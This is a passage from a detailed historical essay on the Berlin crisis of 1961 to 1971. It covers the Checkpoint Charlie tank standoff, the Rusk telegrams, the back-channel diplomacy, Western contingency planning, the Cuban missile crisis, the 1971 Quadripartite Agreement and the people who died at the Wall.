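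Clay also built a replica of the Berlin Wall, and American soldiers practised tearing it down. Clarke shut the project down as soon as he heard of it, but Soviet intelligence had found out before he did. The historian Raymond Garthoff thinks Clay hoped to push the communists back if he got the chance, while Trauschweizer thinks he may only have wanted to frighten them. Either way, Soviet leaders had some reason that autumn to suspect that American tanks near the border might be there to tear down the Wall.

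Kennedy disagreed with Clay about what was at stake. On 8 October he wrote to Clay that, in practice, Washington could accept East German control of the border in return for strong guarantees of Allied access to West Berlin. Clay replied ten days later, arguing that inaction was the greater danger. He expected West Berliners to lose confidence and leave in large numbers, and he warned that a disillusioned West Germany might become neutral.

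### The instructions of 18 October

In September Kennedy had approved a fairly mild response in case the East closed Friedrichstrasse. The Western powers would bar nearly all Soviet personnel from West Berlin, and Watson could move more troops up to the border. Clay wanted to do more, and on 5 October he proposed that a few tanks break through the barrier and take up a defensive position just inside East Berlin while Watson demanded a meeting with the Soviet commander. If Soviet forces confronted them, or East German forces seriously attacked, the tanks would pull back. Clay admitted that this might look weak, but thought it would look much less weak than doing nothing.

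Officials debated the plan in front of Kennedy on 14 October. The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it. State Department officials doubted that it would secure a permanent right of entry and questioned how much it mattered whether the Soviets or the East Germans ran East Berlin. They offered a modified version, which Kennedy accepted.

*Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission at Berlin*, sent on 18 October, contained the new instructions. They applied if the GDR closed the crossing with a physical barrier or "unacceptable demands for documentation". Two or three tanks would force the barrier, demolish anything that blocked the way, then immediately withdraw and wait nearby in the Western sector. A Western commandant would protest to Soviet headquarters at Karlshorst, in East Berlin, and demand an urgent meeting. A press statement would explain that the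 Allies had destroyed an illegal barrier and still held the Soviet Union responsible for free movement.

The State Department hoped this would demonstrate the American claim to a right of entry and make Moscow hesitate before encroaching further. It wanted the tanks out at once because tanks that stayed in East Berlin would be hard to disengage and might raise Berliners' hopes and set off demonstrations that nobody could control.

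It is doubtful that Clay had enough authority over the next ten days to use force if the East Germans infringed the right of entry, though Trauschweizer concludes that he did. The Joint Chiefs were to send the military orders only after Britain and France agreed, and on 26 October Rusk told Clay that the British were strongly opposed and that the three allies might never agree. During those days East German police made the kind of demand the instructions described, but American tanks did not demolish anything.

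### The armed escorts

On the evening of 22 October, Allan Lightner, the head of the US mission, and his wife drove up to the crossing on their way to the opera in East Berlin. East German police asked for their papers, and the couple refused to show them. Eventually a squad of armed American soldiers walked Lightner past the police, with armoured personnel carriers behind them. Solovyev later complained that the head of the American military police had entered GDR territory with nine armed men, and had done so again within half an hour.

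Lieutenant Colonel Lazarev, a Soviet political adviser, came to the crossing that night. He admitted that the East German police had exceeded their authority and promised it would not happen again. But the next day East German media blamed the Americans, and on 24 October the police turned away two more American vehicles. Trauschweizer thinks it is unclear whether Lazarev's concession was genuine. By 25 October Solovyev was defending everything the police had done, so Lazarev had either spoken too freely or lost the argument with his superiors.

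The police stopped another car on 25 October, and soldiers in jeeps escorted it through. Trauschweizer gives the number of jeeps as three, while Solovyev said there were five, carrying 20 soldiers ready to fight. After consulting Clay, Watson sent ten M-48 tanks to the crossing. The Army Heritage Center Foundation's *Standoff in Berlin* dates their arrival to 26 October, but on the 25th Solovyev was already complaining about military equipment the Americans had moved to the border that day. In the evening a Reuters correspondent in East Berlin counted 30 Soviet tanks approaching Friedrichstrasse. At first they stayed back from the crossing.

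### Rusk's telegram of 26 October

At 1 p.m. on 26 October, Clay cabled Rusk to ask what he thought of a raid in force, in which American troops would drive quickly and fairly deep into East Berlin and tear down parts of the Wall on the way back.

Rusk rejected the idea that day in a secret reply, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission at Berlin* of 26 October. He wrote that Washington had long since decided that "entry into East Berlin is not a vital interest" that would justify determined use of force, and had therefore "acquiesced in the building of the wall". He added that officials should admit to one another that they had gone a long way towards accepting that the Soviets could "isolate their unwilling subjects" in East Berlin, as they had in other places they controlled.

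Rusk was extending Kennedy's August policy. The United States had let the Wall go up, so it could not sensibly fight over the terms on which its diplomats drove through it. Foy Kohler, the assistant secretary who drafted the telegram, noted on it that Rusk had approved the text "after consideration with President", so Clay was reading Kennedy's view as well as Rusk's.

Popular accounts tend to make two mistakes about this telegram, and Kempe's article for the Atlantic Council contains both. He quotes Rusk as writing that "entry into Berlin" was not a vital interest, omitting the word "East", which makes Rusk appear to give up the whole city. But later in the telegram Rusk referred to "our basic vital interests as regards West Berlin and access thereto". Kempe also says Clay received the telegram during the standoff, as an order to retreat while more Soviet tanks were arriving. Rusk actually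 sent it the day before the tanks met, in reply to a proposal to attack the Wall.

Much of the telegram is about the allies. Rusk was having trouble persuading them to face the prospect of armed conflict even over West Berlin, and he did not want to use up their support on credentials, which the British handled differently. He was willing to protest and to assert American rights "by every method short of force", but not to the point where it became "a demonstration of impotence". He also thought a raid would raise hopes among West Berliners and West Germans that the United States had no intention of fulfilling. If Thompson's protests in Moscow failed, Washington would have to reconsider its approach.

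### Ten tanks on each side

With the raid ruled out, the American tanks left the crossing on the afternoon of 27 October. They returned within fifteen minutes because seven Soviet tanks had moved up to the border. The Soviet tanks then withdrew. Shortly afterwards Marshal Ivan Konev, whom Moscow had brought out of retirement to run its operations in Berlin, sent ten tanks forward on Khrushchev's orders.

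The two lines of ten tanks stood less than 100 yards apart. According to Kempe, about two dozen more tanks were in reserve nearby, and about 500 spectators stood in the side streets. Lieutenant Colonel Thomas Tyree, an American tank commander, worried that a nervous soldier might fire his weapon or that a driver might step on the accelerator by mistake. At least one East German used the guards' distraction to run across to West Berlin.

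Clay called a press conference and announced that the Soviet tanks had proved East German sovereignty was a fiction. According to Kempe, Khrushchev had ordered the crews to hide their tanks' national markings and wear plain black uniforms so that he could deny the tanks were Soviet. The disguise fooled nobody, but it suggests that he had foreseen what Clay was trying to make him concede.

Kennedy and Clay spoke by telephone twice that day. In the first call, shortly before noon in Washington, Clay promised not to send a force into East Berlin for several days, and to ask before sending one after that. During the second, an aide told Clay that 20 more Soviet tanks were on their way, which would bring the Soviet total to 30, as many as the Americans had in the whole city. Clay took the exact match as a sign that the Soviets did not intend to do anything more. This was reasonable, since Konev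 could have brought many more tanks if he had wanted to overwhelm the garrison.

Accounts differ on Kennedy's mood during this second call with Clay. In Kempe's version, Kennedy told Clay not to lose his nerve, and Clay answered that he was more worried about nerves in Washington. In Trauschweizer's, Clay asked about Kennedy's advisers, and Kennedy replied that many of them had lost their nerve but he had not. The story comes largely from Clay, who had an interest in remembering Kennedy as steady and supportive of him.

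The Soviet tanks began to leave at half past ten on the morning of 28 October, some of them decorated with garlands from the East German youth organisation. The American tanks followed half an hour later. Estimates of the standoff's length usually range from 16 to 18 hours, and the AlliiertenMuseum's *The Second Berlin Crisis, 1958 to 1962* gives 16. Some variation is understandable because tanks came and went on the first afternoon. The Army Heritage Center Foundation gives more than 24 hours, which is too long for a standoff that started one afternoon and ended the next morning.

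### Robert Kennedy and Georgi Bolshakov

Most recent accounts credit a back channel, a private line between leaders that bypasses their foreign ministries, with ending the standoff. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, had been meeting for about six months with Georgi Bolshakov, who edited a Soviet magazine in Washington and worked for Soviet intelligence. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked in the Kennedy White House, recalled that Robert Kennedy passed on a message that the president wanted the Soviets to "take their tanks out of there in twenty-four hours". The Soviet tanks left the next morning, and Robert Kennedy later said that Bolshakov had delivered effectively when it mattered.

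Trauschweizer considers this enough to conclude that the two men negotiated the end of the standoff, although the official record was still closed when he wrote. The evidence is weaker than his conclusion suggests. According to Kempe, Robert Kennedy did not write down the details, so the story depends on what he and Schlesinger later remembered. Both were loyal to the president, and the story reflects well on the Kennedy brothers.

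A letter Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy on 9 November seems to support the claim that Robert Kennedy carried a request to withdraw the tanks. Khrushchev wrote that he had recently learned of the president's concern about Berlin through Robert Kennedy. He regretted the incidents of late October and agreed that a period of calm was needed. This confirms that Robert Kennedy carried messages about Berlin that autumn. But the State Department's editors presume that Khrushchev meant a conversation between Robert Kennedy and Bolshakov on 7 November, ten days after the tanks had gone. They found no record that would settle the date, so they may be wrong. Even so, Khrushchev described an appeal for calm and did not mention a request to withdraw tanks.

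It is also unclear what Khrushchev got in return. A request to pull back within a day gave him no reason by itself to go first. Kempe notes that American soldiers stopped escorting civilians across from then on, which could have been what the Americans offered in exchange. They certainly made that concession. On 28 October, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow, Rusk instructed Thompson to tell Gromyko that the United States had deferred further escorted entry by civilian officials, to allow a "cooling-off period". The telegram was probably too late to have prompted the withdrawal, since it was still before dawn in Washington when the tanks started to leave. If Khrushchev knew of the concession in time, he must have heard of it another way, and Bolshakov is the obvious candidate.

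Robert Kennedy probably sent a message, and it may have included a promise to stop the escorts. It is less certain that the message caused the withdrawal, because Khrushchev had already blocked the escorts by matching the American tanks one for one and had nothing more to gain by leaving his tanks where an accident could start a battle.

### Was Clay reckless?

Rusk later called the episode "the silly confrontation at Checkpoint Charlie" and blamed Clay's "macho inclinations". Most recent historians have been nearly as critical of Clay. Lawrence Freedman describes the standoff as the sort of situation Kennedy dreaded, a contrived incident over a secondary issue that could have led to a tank battle in the middle of Berlin. The Swiss historian Christof Münger thinks Clay acted on his own and presented Kennedy with a fait accompli.

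Trauschweizer rejects that last charge. Clay had explained his reasoning to Rusk weeks before Lightner went to the opera, and Kennedy was present on 14 October when officials debated using tanks. Kennedy had also left the limits of Clay's authority vague. Trauschweizer argues that Kennedy supported the pressure because showing a willingness to use force strengthened his negotiating position. Once Soviet tanks had appeared, any talks would be between Washington and Moscow, without Ulbricht.

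Trauschweizer is persuasive about Clay's consultation with Washington. Clay asked permission for a raid, the most dangerous thing he wanted to do, and dropped it when Rusk refused. The ten American tanks stayed on their own side of the sector border. But Trauschweizer makes Kennedy sound more committed to Clay's methods than the records support. Kennedy considered Rusk's telegram of refusal before Rusk approved it. When he met Norstad on 7 November, Kennedy himself brought up "the problem of General Clay" and said he hoped Clay would not resign dramatically. Trauschweizer concedes that Kennedy may have been "conflicted", which fits this evidence better.

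Clay's claim to have succeeded depends on what the Soviet tanks proved. Solovyev had told Watson on 25 October that checks at Friedrichstrasse were the GDR's affair, but two days later Soviet soldiers were there to enforce them, which exposed the GDR's dependence on Moscow. According to the AlliiertenMuseum, the tanks also suggested that Moscow still stood by the city's four-power status and signalled that it did not want the conflict to escalate. Smyser believed that Clay had kept open for negotiation an issue that Ulbricht, and perhaps Khrushchev, had hoped to settle by force.

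But the Western governments had never doubted that the Soviet Union had final authority in East Berlin, and they had been sending it their protests since August. The demonstration did not make Moscow take over the checks either. Trauschweizer writes in a note that it fundamentally altered the two superpowers' negotiating positions, but Rusk did not think so at the time. On 7 November he told the British ambassador that the trouble at Friedrichstrasse had undermined the American and British case for talks with Moscow. The French and West Germans, who were wary of negotiating, could now say that they had warned against it.

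The danger of the standoff is harder to judge. Clay was right that Khrushchev did not want to fight, and the Soviet commanders' care in matching the number of American tanks supports him. But he paid less attention to the risk of a misunderstanding. Soviet leaders knew that American soldiers had been rehearsing an assault on the Wall, and Clay had asked to carry out such an assault. If the American tanks had rolled forward on 27 October, even by accident, a Soviet commander could reasonably have concluded that the assault had begun, and Clay's correct reading of Khrushchev would not have let him control what happened next.

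### Entry to East Berlin afterwards

In the same message of 28 October that deferred the escorts, Rusk told Gromyko that he hoped the two governments could agree on a procedure for normal entry. If Gromyko responded at all positively, Thompson could offer to have Americans in civilian clothes show their papers if the Soviet Union reopened all 12 access points in the city. Rusk was evidently willing to trade away the principle that Clay had been defending.

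At a Kremlin reception on 7 November, just before a concert, Gromyko casually told Thompson that he did not plan to reply, because Berlin had calmed down and the matter could be considered a "stand-off". Thompson said he was astonished and pointed out that Berlin was calm only because the Americans had stopped sending their civilians across.

The US mission in Berlin now saw two bad choices. American civilians could show their papers to East German police, with Soviet civilians doing the same on the Western side, or they could stay out of East Berlin. The mission preferred staying out because it would preserve the principle, even if nobody could enforce it, and would leave the GDR unsure how the Americans would react to checks on the autobahn. Mission officials admitted that this would help seal the division of the city. Washington was leaning towards reciprocal checks, which Clay opposed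 because he thought they would still concede East German sovereignty.

According to a declassified American account at the National Archives, the result was that only American personnel in uniform continued to enter East Berlin without showing identification to the East German police. Solovyev had stated this rule to Watson two days before the tanks met. The East Germans had gained the right to check civilians, and Western soldiers kept the free passage that Solovyev had never disputed.

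Norstad told Kennedy on 7 November that he still had instructions to use force if the East sealed Friedrichstrasse and offered no other crossing. He had also told Watson to be ready to knock down four or five other gates. But he doubted that the Americans could reasonably fight over which gate they used if the East merely moved the crossing to another street, and Kennedy appeared to agree.

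## How far the Wall settled the Berlin question, 1961 to 1971

By the time Kennedy and Norstad discussed the gates in November 1961, Khrushchev had already withdrawn his deadline. On 17 October he told the Soviet Communist Party's congress that he would not insist on signing a German peace treaty by the end of the year, because the Western powers seemed ready to look for a solution. Both the exodus and the ultimatum had ended within ten weeks of the border closing, so many people understandably think the Wall ended the crisis. In O'Donnell's memoir, Kennedy says so himself in August 1961.

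The Wall ended the exodus. About 5,000 people escaped across the Berlin border over the next 28 years, fewer than had left the GDR in an average week of July 1961. It is less clear that the Wall ended the ultimatum. Khrushchev had let an earlier deadline lapse in 1959, when the border was open, and he had told Ulbricht that the closure would be a means of pressure. He still wanted a peace treaty and the withdrawal of Western troops.

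### The talks of 1961 and 1962

Gromyko met Rusk and Kennedy that autumn. Time's *The Cold War* reported that Kennedy told reporters afterwards that on the substance "we are not in sight of land". Some Western officials thought they might not need an agreement. According to a news report of 3 January 1962, which appears in Realtime 1960s' *Allies Seek "Live and Let Live" Arrangement in Berlin*, they hoped that the GDR would get a chance to recover behind the Wall, the West would keep its routes to West Berlin, and both sides would observe the arrangement mainly to avoid war. This is very close to a tacit settlement, but in January 1962 it was only what one side hoped for.

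Thompson spent that winter sounding out Gromyko in Moscow and made little progress. In March Rusk and Gromyko met in Geneva, where Gromyko asked for a German peace treaty, a change in West Berlin's "abnormal situation", and more respect for the GDR's sovereignty, none of which the Wall had achieved. According to the Office of the Historian, Rusk replied with the three essentials, the last now worded as West Berlin's freedom to choose its own way of life. On 22 March he suggested that the two governments simply acknowledge they were unlikely to agree.

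The talks moved to Washington in April, where Rusk met Anatoly Dobrynin, the new Soviet ambassador. Their first meeting lasted 65 minutes and produced little new, according to the press report *Discussions on Berlin Open* in Papers Past. The Americans were proposing an international authority to run the access routes, with five Western members, five communist ones and three neutrals. The Office of the Historian's *Index* to the Berlin records of 1962 and 1963 lists this as the "5–5–3 proposal". The West Germans disliked the plan because it would have given the GDR a formal part in running the routes and the neutrals the deciding votes.

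Somebody in Bonn leaked the American proposals to the press. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in May Rusk and the West German foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, agreed that they could not establish who had done it or why. On 5 May, nearly nine months after the border closed, Rusk told NATO's governing council that Moscow had made no significant move to meet Western interests but did not seem to want a military crisis. The other governments still considered Berlin the most difficult and dangerous problem the alliance faced, according to NATO's *Extract from C-R(62)23* (1962).

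### What Rusk told Dobrynin

On 30 May 1962 Rusk told Dobrynin, a Soviet official, that the Wall and the further absorption of East Berlin into the GDR broke four-power agreements, and that the Americans liked neither. But "taking account of the interests of both sides", and of the problem East Germany posed for Moscow, he said, "we did not do anything about them". The American memorandum of the conversation is in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XV, Berlin Crisis, 1962-1963*. Martin Hillenbrand, a State Department official, wrote it as a summary, so the exact words may be his rather than Rusk's.

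Rusk had admitted as much in October 1961, but in a secret telegram to Clay, a fellow American. Now he was telling the Soviet government, through Dobrynin, that American inaction had been deliberate and had taken Soviet interests into account. He added that Washington had not thought it in its own interest for refugees to keep leaving in such numbers. Before the closure, Khrushchev had had to guess at the American attitude.

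Rusk said this because he wanted something in return. He complained that Moscow had gained the Wall and East Berlin, was treating possible agreements on wider subjects such as nuclear weapons and borders as points already won, and had done nothing to accommodate American interests in West Berlin. Moscow had proposed three schemes to replace the Western garrisons, two of them with troops from neutral or smaller countries for three to five years, and Rusk regarded all three as ways of reducing or removing the American position. He thought the Berlin question was still unsettled after the Wall because the Soviet Union had received its half of a bargain and was refusing the American half.

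He wanted to stabilise Berlin on the basis of two facts, that Germany was divided and that the West was in West Berlin. The Americans had given Gromyko a paper in Geneva on how to do this. Under its terms, Moscow would not have to recognise the Western right to keep troops in West Berlin, and Washington would not have to recognise the GDR. Khrushchev could even sign a treaty with the East Germans, as long as it changed nothing in practice. Rusk described the paper's purpose as "how to manage disagreement".

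Khrushchev had recently told Kennedy's press secretary, Pierre Salinger, that he could not recognise a Western right to keep troops in the city. Rusk asked whether this was like the American refusal to recognise the GDR. If so, he said, it would "open up further possibilities", presumably because each government could then tolerate the other's position without approving it.

Dobrynin did not take up the offer. He said the GDR already controlled 95 percent of the traffic to West Berlin, and that after a peace treaty the Soviet Union would hand it control of the remaining 5 percent, the Allied military traffic. This was still Khrushchev's threat of 1958, but without a deadline.

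Three weeks later Rusk looked over the Wall from a platform at Potsdamer Platz. He called it "an affront to human dignity" and said it would eventually be broken, according to Realtime 1960s' *Secretary Rusk Views the Berlin Wall*. He had told Dobrynin only that Washington had let the Wall stand, which was consistent with condemning it.

### Flights, and a plan for war

While Thompson was talking to Gromyko in February and March 1962, Soviet aircraft interfered with Western flights to Berlin. Soviet officers announced that they were reserving certain altitudes in the air corridors for their own planes. Soviet fighters flew close to Allied aircraft, and some Soviet planes dropped strips of metal foil to confuse radar. The Western powers refused to accept the reservations and kept flying. The interference stopped at the end of March without a collision or an agreement.

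Seven months after turning down Ulbricht's air proposals as too dangerous, Khrushchev took a smaller risk in the same air corridors. The Soviet Union would have had little reason to do this if it had already accepted the status quo in West Berlin. But it did not shoot at anyone, and it gave up when the Allies kept flying, which suggests that Khrushchev was looking for a concession he could get without much risk.

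Kennedy's government had prepared for something worse. On 23 October 1961, the day after the first armed escort at Friedrichstrasse, it issued a graduated plan for a blocked route to Berlin. Officials called it Poodle Blanket, because they had cut it down from a much longer list of possible responses known as the horse blanket. The plan had four stages:

1. If Soviet or East German forces interfered with access without cutting it off, the Allies would send a small probe down the autobahn, no larger than a platoon, and put fighter escorts in the air.
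2. If the obstruction became serious and continued, NATO would mobilise and reinforce. Meanwhile it would use trade embargoes, harassment at sea and the United Nations.
3. If the routes stayed closed, the Allies would fight without nuclear weapons. They could blockade Soviet shipping, attack from the air, or send a division or more into East Germany.
4. If that failed, they would use nuclear weapons, beginning with a few strikes to show they were serious, then using more on the battlefield, and finally fighting a general nuclear war.

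The plan gave Kennedy more choices than surrender or all-out war, and the long second stage gave Moscow time to reconsider. The plan's weakest part was the fourth stage, because nobody could be sure that a nuclear war would stay small. The chapter *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963* in *America's Cold Warrior* explains that Paul Nitze, the assistant secretary of defense who oversaw much of the planning, opposed limited nuclear options for West Berlin. At a White House meeting on 10 October 1961, he argued that a small nuclear attack would tempt the Soviet Union to launch a large one, and that the United States should therefore seriously consider launching a large one first. The chapter calls his approach just as calamitous as the action he favoured against Cuba.

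Poodle Blanket covered the routes to West Berlin but had no stage for reopening the sector border. The allies were still working on the plan in 1962, when they discussed how many troops each would contribute and whether France would join a mobilisation.

### Berlin and the missiles in Cuba

In September 1962 Khrushchev told Stewart Udall, Kennedy's interior secretary, that he would leave Berlin alone until after the American congressional elections in November and then make Kennedy choose between war and a peace treaty. Soviet ships were already carrying nuclear missiles to Cuba. Some historians think he meant to reveal the missiles and reopen the Berlin question from a stronger position, although he never explicitly stated such a plan.

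American spy planes photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Kennedy hesitated to bomb them partly because he worried that if he attacked or blockaded Cuba, Khrushchev would do the same to West Berlin. When he announced a naval blockade on 22 October, he warned Moscow against any hostile move elsewhere, naming West Berlin. He also had Nitze run a subcommittee on Berlin and NATO to plan for a Soviet response in Berlin.

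Khrushchev did not reply in Berlin. His aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled that when a deputy foreign minister suggested putting pressure on West Berlin, Khrushchev sharply told him to keep such advice to himself. Khrushchev was already in one confrontation and did not want a second in a city Kennedy had said for fifteen months he would fight for. On 28 October he agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

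Kempe argues that Kennedy's acceptance of the Wall helped cause this crisis by teaching Khrushchev that Kennedy would give way. The suspicion is reasonable, because both operations used surprise to present Kennedy with a fait accompli. Penkovsky's report that Soviet leaders saw the Wall as a first pill for Kennedy to swallow also supports it.

But Khrushchev had other reasons to send missiles to Cuba. The United States had backed an invasion of the island in April 1961 and might try again. It also had its own missiles in Turkey. In October 1961 it had announced that it was far ahead in long-range nuclear weapons, and putting medium-range missiles in Cuba was a quick way to narrow the gap. In his memoirs Khrushchev stressed the defence of Cuba and the balance of missiles. If he thought Kennedy was weak, he could have concluded this from the failed invasion or the Vienna summit, both of which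 came before the Wall. Rusk's frankness with Dobrynin cannot have encouraged him to send the missiles, because the Soviet leadership had approved the plan six days earlier.

Khrushchev's secrecy is also a problem for Kempe's argument. He hid the missiles because he expected Kennedy to try to stop them if Kennedy found out in time. A leader who had learned from Berlin that Kennedy would tolerate anything could have sent them openly, as Castro's government had suggested.

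The argument is stronger if it is narrowed to Kennedy's eagerness to negotiate. In *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975* (2010), the historian Marc Trachtenberg writes that from mid-1961 Kennedy was offering Moscow a general understanding. The United States would respect the Soviet position in Eastern Europe and keep West Germany from becoming a nuclear power, and the Soviet Union would accept the status quo in Berlin. Soviet leaders thought Kennedy was making concessions because he feared war, so they kept the crisis going to see what more they could get. On this account, his eagerness to negotiate encouraged them more than his refusal to knock down the Wall did. This explains why Soviet pressure on Berlin continued into 1962, but only partly explains why Khrushchev chose to put missiles in Cuba.

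After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev stopped setting deadlines. In late November 1962, four years after his first ultimatum, East German guards were putting up Christmas trees at Checkpoint Charlie. Time's *Berlin* reported that Khrushchev had just sent Ulbricht a message that did not mention a separate peace treaty.

### The case for 1963

Historians who look beyond the city tend to put the settlement later than August 1961. Rolf Steininger's history of the crisis, which Giauque (2002) reviewed, covers 1958 to 1963. Trachtenberg (1999) makes the fullest case for the later date in *A Constructed Peace*. He thinks the main issue in the Cold War was how much power West Germany would have, and above all whether it would get nuclear weapons. In his view, both superpowers could have lived with the existing division of Europe. But the Soviet Union could not live with a nuclear-armed West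 Germany that might try to change that division, and Berlin was where Moscow could apply pressure.

It took until 1963 to settle the Berlin question. Germany would stay divided, Western troops would stay in West Berlin, and West Germany would stay non-nuclear. American forces would also stay in Europe, and the other terms depended on this. With American soldiers on their territory, the West Germans had less need for a bomb of their own. Without a West German bomb, the Soviet Union had less to fear and less reason to threaten Berlin.

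On this view, the Western allies had to settle matters among themselves first. The Kirkus review of *A Constructed Peace* notes that Trachtenberg gives relations among the main NATO countries at least as much weight as relations with Moscow. In January 1963 Adenauer signed a treaty with de Gaulle that alarmed Washington, because it might have drawn West Germany into a separate European bloc with its own nuclear force. According to the Office of the Historian's *January–June 1963*, his government sent the official Karl Carstens to discuss the American reaction. The West German parliament then added a preamble reaffirming the country's ties to NATO and the United States. In August West Germany signed the treaty that the Americans, British and Soviets had just concluded in Moscow, banning all but underground nuclear tests, and in October Adenauer retired.

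Unlike a settlement date of August 1961, Trachtenberg's account can explain why Khrushchev kept pressing for the removal of Western troops for at least a year after the Wall went up. If he had wanted only to keep the GDR from losing its people, he could have stopped once the Wall was built.

But Khrushchev's private talks of 1958 and 1959 suggest he worried more about the GDR's weakness than about a German bomb, and he may have kept up the pressure after the Wall because he still wanted recognition for the GDR. The timing does not fit perfectly either, since talk of ultimatums faded in the weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, months before West Germany signed the test ban treaty.

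The German nuclear question also remained open after 1963. For several years, NATO kept discussing a shared nuclear fleet that would have West German crews. West Germany gave up the nuclear option more formally through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which conservatives resented. Krieger (1995), in *The Germans and the Nuclear Question*, describes the objections of the diplomat and politician Alois Mertes, who thought the treaty would freeze Germany in an inferior position. *Equal Security*, a history of the later arms talks between the superpowers, links the settlement of the German question to that treaty and notes that historians still contest Trachtenberg's interpretation.

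Soviet conduct after Cuba is the best evidence for dating the settlement of West Berlin to about 1963. Talks continued that year without a deadline. The Office of the Historian's *June–October 1963* records that Rusk met Khrushchev in August. In October Soviet officers held up American convoys on the autobahn in a dispute over whether soldiers had to get out of their trucks to be counted. Kennedy and his senior advisers followed the incidents closely. The convoys got through, and the two sides later settled on a routine for counting passengers.

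For six years Khrushchev had threatened to end Western rights in Berlin by signing a treaty with the GDR. On 12 June 1964 he signed a treaty of friendship that left those rights intact. It explicitly kept earlier international agreements in force, including Potsdam, and he did not give the GDR control of Allied traffic.

In August 1961, the two sides settled only the question of the sector border. The United States accepted that the GDR could close it and never seriously challenged that again. The Soviet Union accepted the Western position in West Berlin only after testing it in the air corridors and backing down over Cuba. The Wall still made the later settlement possible, because while hundreds of thousands of people a year were leaving the GDR, Khrushchev could not have let West Berlin stay as it was without risking the loss of an ally.

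### The agreement of 1971

Even after 1964 the status quo was clearer for soldiers than for civilians. Allied convoys and aircraft usually got through, but Western governments had no firm agreement that protected West Germans on the roads and railways. When the West German parliament met in West Berlin in April 1965, Soviet jets flew low over the city and the East Germans held up traffic. In 1968 the GDR began to require passports and visas from West Germans travelling to West Berlin. Diplomats made some progress in 1967 and 1968, until the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. Conflicting legal arguments and administrative practices repeatedly hindered attempts to ease tension over the city, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Berlin, Besuch Richard Nixon* (2014).

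By 1970 both sides had a stronger reason to settle the Berlin question. Willy Brandt, now the West German chancellor, signed a treaty in Moscow that accepted Europe's existing borders, but his government would not ratify it without a satisfactory agreement on Berlin. The ambassadors of the four powers began formal talks in March 1970. The hardest bargaining took place in a back channel among the American ambassador in Bonn, his Soviet counterpart, and Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr. The four ambassadors signed the Quadripartite Agreement on 3 September 1971.

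The four governments reached agreement by wording the text to avoid the legal dispute, much as Rusk had suggested in 1962. The Western powers held that four-power status covered the whole city, while the Soviet Union held that only West Berlin was under discussion. The general provisions therefore referred to "the relevant area" without naming it. The governments agreed that, "irrespective of the differences in legal views", the existing situation "shall not be changed unilaterally". Each side could therefore sign without giving up its claims.

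The practical terms went beyond existing practice. The Soviet Union declared that civilian traffic between West Germany and West Berlin would be unimpeded, now taking responsibility for what Dobrynin had called the GDR's business. West Berliners could visit East Berlin and the GDR. In return, the Western powers confirmed that West Berlin was not part of West Germany, limited the official business West German politicians could conduct there, and allowed the Soviet Union to open a consulate.

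The two German governments could not agree on a translation of the 1971 Quadripartite Agreement. The English text provided for "ties" between West Berlin and West Germany, which the West Germans translated with a word for political bonds and the East Germans with one that can mean little more than transport links. They argued about the difference for years, but traffic to and from West Berlin moved more easily and disputes over access became less dangerous.

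By 1971, ten years after the border closed, the four powers had put much of the tacit settlement in writing. Their agreement did not mention the Wall or give East Germans the right to leave.

### The people behind the Wall

Ida Siekmann was the first person to die at the Wall. On 22 August 1961, a day before her 59th birthday, she jumped from the third floor of her building on Bernauer Strasse, where the pavement belonged to West Berlin. Two days later East German police shot Günter Litfin, who was 24, as he tried to swim across a harbour to the West. In the first three weeks East German authorities arrested thousands of people for offences such as "slandering the state", according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Klöckner* (2026).

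The current documented count of people who died at the Wall is at least 140. It includes people shot by guards, people who died in accidents there, and people who killed themselves when their escape failed (Chronik der Mauer, 2020). About 100 of the 140 were trying to escape, and eight were East German border guards. The Stiftung Berliner Mauer's *140 People* (2026) still used the figure for a reading of all 140 biographies in August 2026.

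Before Hertle and Nooke's project began in 2005, official counts of the Wall's victims ranged from 78 to 122, and a private group counted more than 200. Hertle and Nooke (2016) explain that the totals varied with the purpose, date and basis of each count. Their project examined the cases one by one. It first published 136 names and had reached 140 by August 2017, according to ZZF's *The Victims at the Berlin Wall, 1961-1989*.

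Figures higher than the documented 140 still circulate. The private group has claimed 245 deaths in Berlin after the Wall went up, according to Stol.it's *Berliner Mauer*. On the 65th anniversary, the German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, spoke of at least 260, according to ZDFheute's *Berlin erinnert an 65 Jahre Mauerbau* (2026). The documented count leaves out at least 251 travellers who died during or after checks at the Berlin crossings, according to Abendzeitung's *Aus Geschichte lernen* (2026). Most of them had heart attacks.

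The death of Peter Fechter showed what Western acquiescence meant for an individual. On 17 August 1962 Fechter, an 18-year-old bricklayer, ran for the Wall near Checkpoint Charlie with a friend. The friend got over, but East German guards shot Fechter, who fell on the eastern side and lay there calling for help for most of an hour. West Berlin police threw him bandages. American soldiers nearby did not cross the border to fetch him, and he was dead or dying when East German guards carried him away. For several days West Berliners protested against the Americans as well as the GDR, and threw stones at buses carrying Soviet soldiers.

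Many more people lost contact with their families. From late August 1961 West Berliners could not visit relatives in East Berlin. Rusk proposed a joint technical commission to Dobrynin in May 1962, partly so that families could meet, but nothing came of it. In December 1963 West Berlin's government and the GDR agreed on passes for the Christmas holidays. The two sides stated in the text that they could not agree on names for each other's offices and places. West Berliners made about 1.2 million visits in just over two weeks. Similar agreements followed until 1966. After that, most people had to wait until the 1971 agreement took effect in 1972.

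East Germans had fewer chances to travel in the other direction. From 1964 the GDR let pensioners visit the West, since it had little to lose if they stayed there. Most people of working age needed permission to leave and rarely got it during the 28 years the Wall stood. The GDR also forced thousands of people to move away from places near the border with West Germany, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Berlin erinnert an Mauerbau vor 65 Jahren* (2026). On 5 February 1989, nine months before the Wall opened, border guards shot Chris Gueffroy, a 20-year-old waiter who had heard that they no longer had orders to fire.

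## Why an arrangement nobody signed could hold

The Wall stood for 28 years, although no Western government ever promised to leave it alone and no agreement signed in 1961 obliged the Soviet Union to leave West Berlin alone.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling had already explained how rivals can keep to an arrangement like this. He called the process tacit bargaining, in which the parties communicate incompletely or not at all.

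### How rivals settle on the same line

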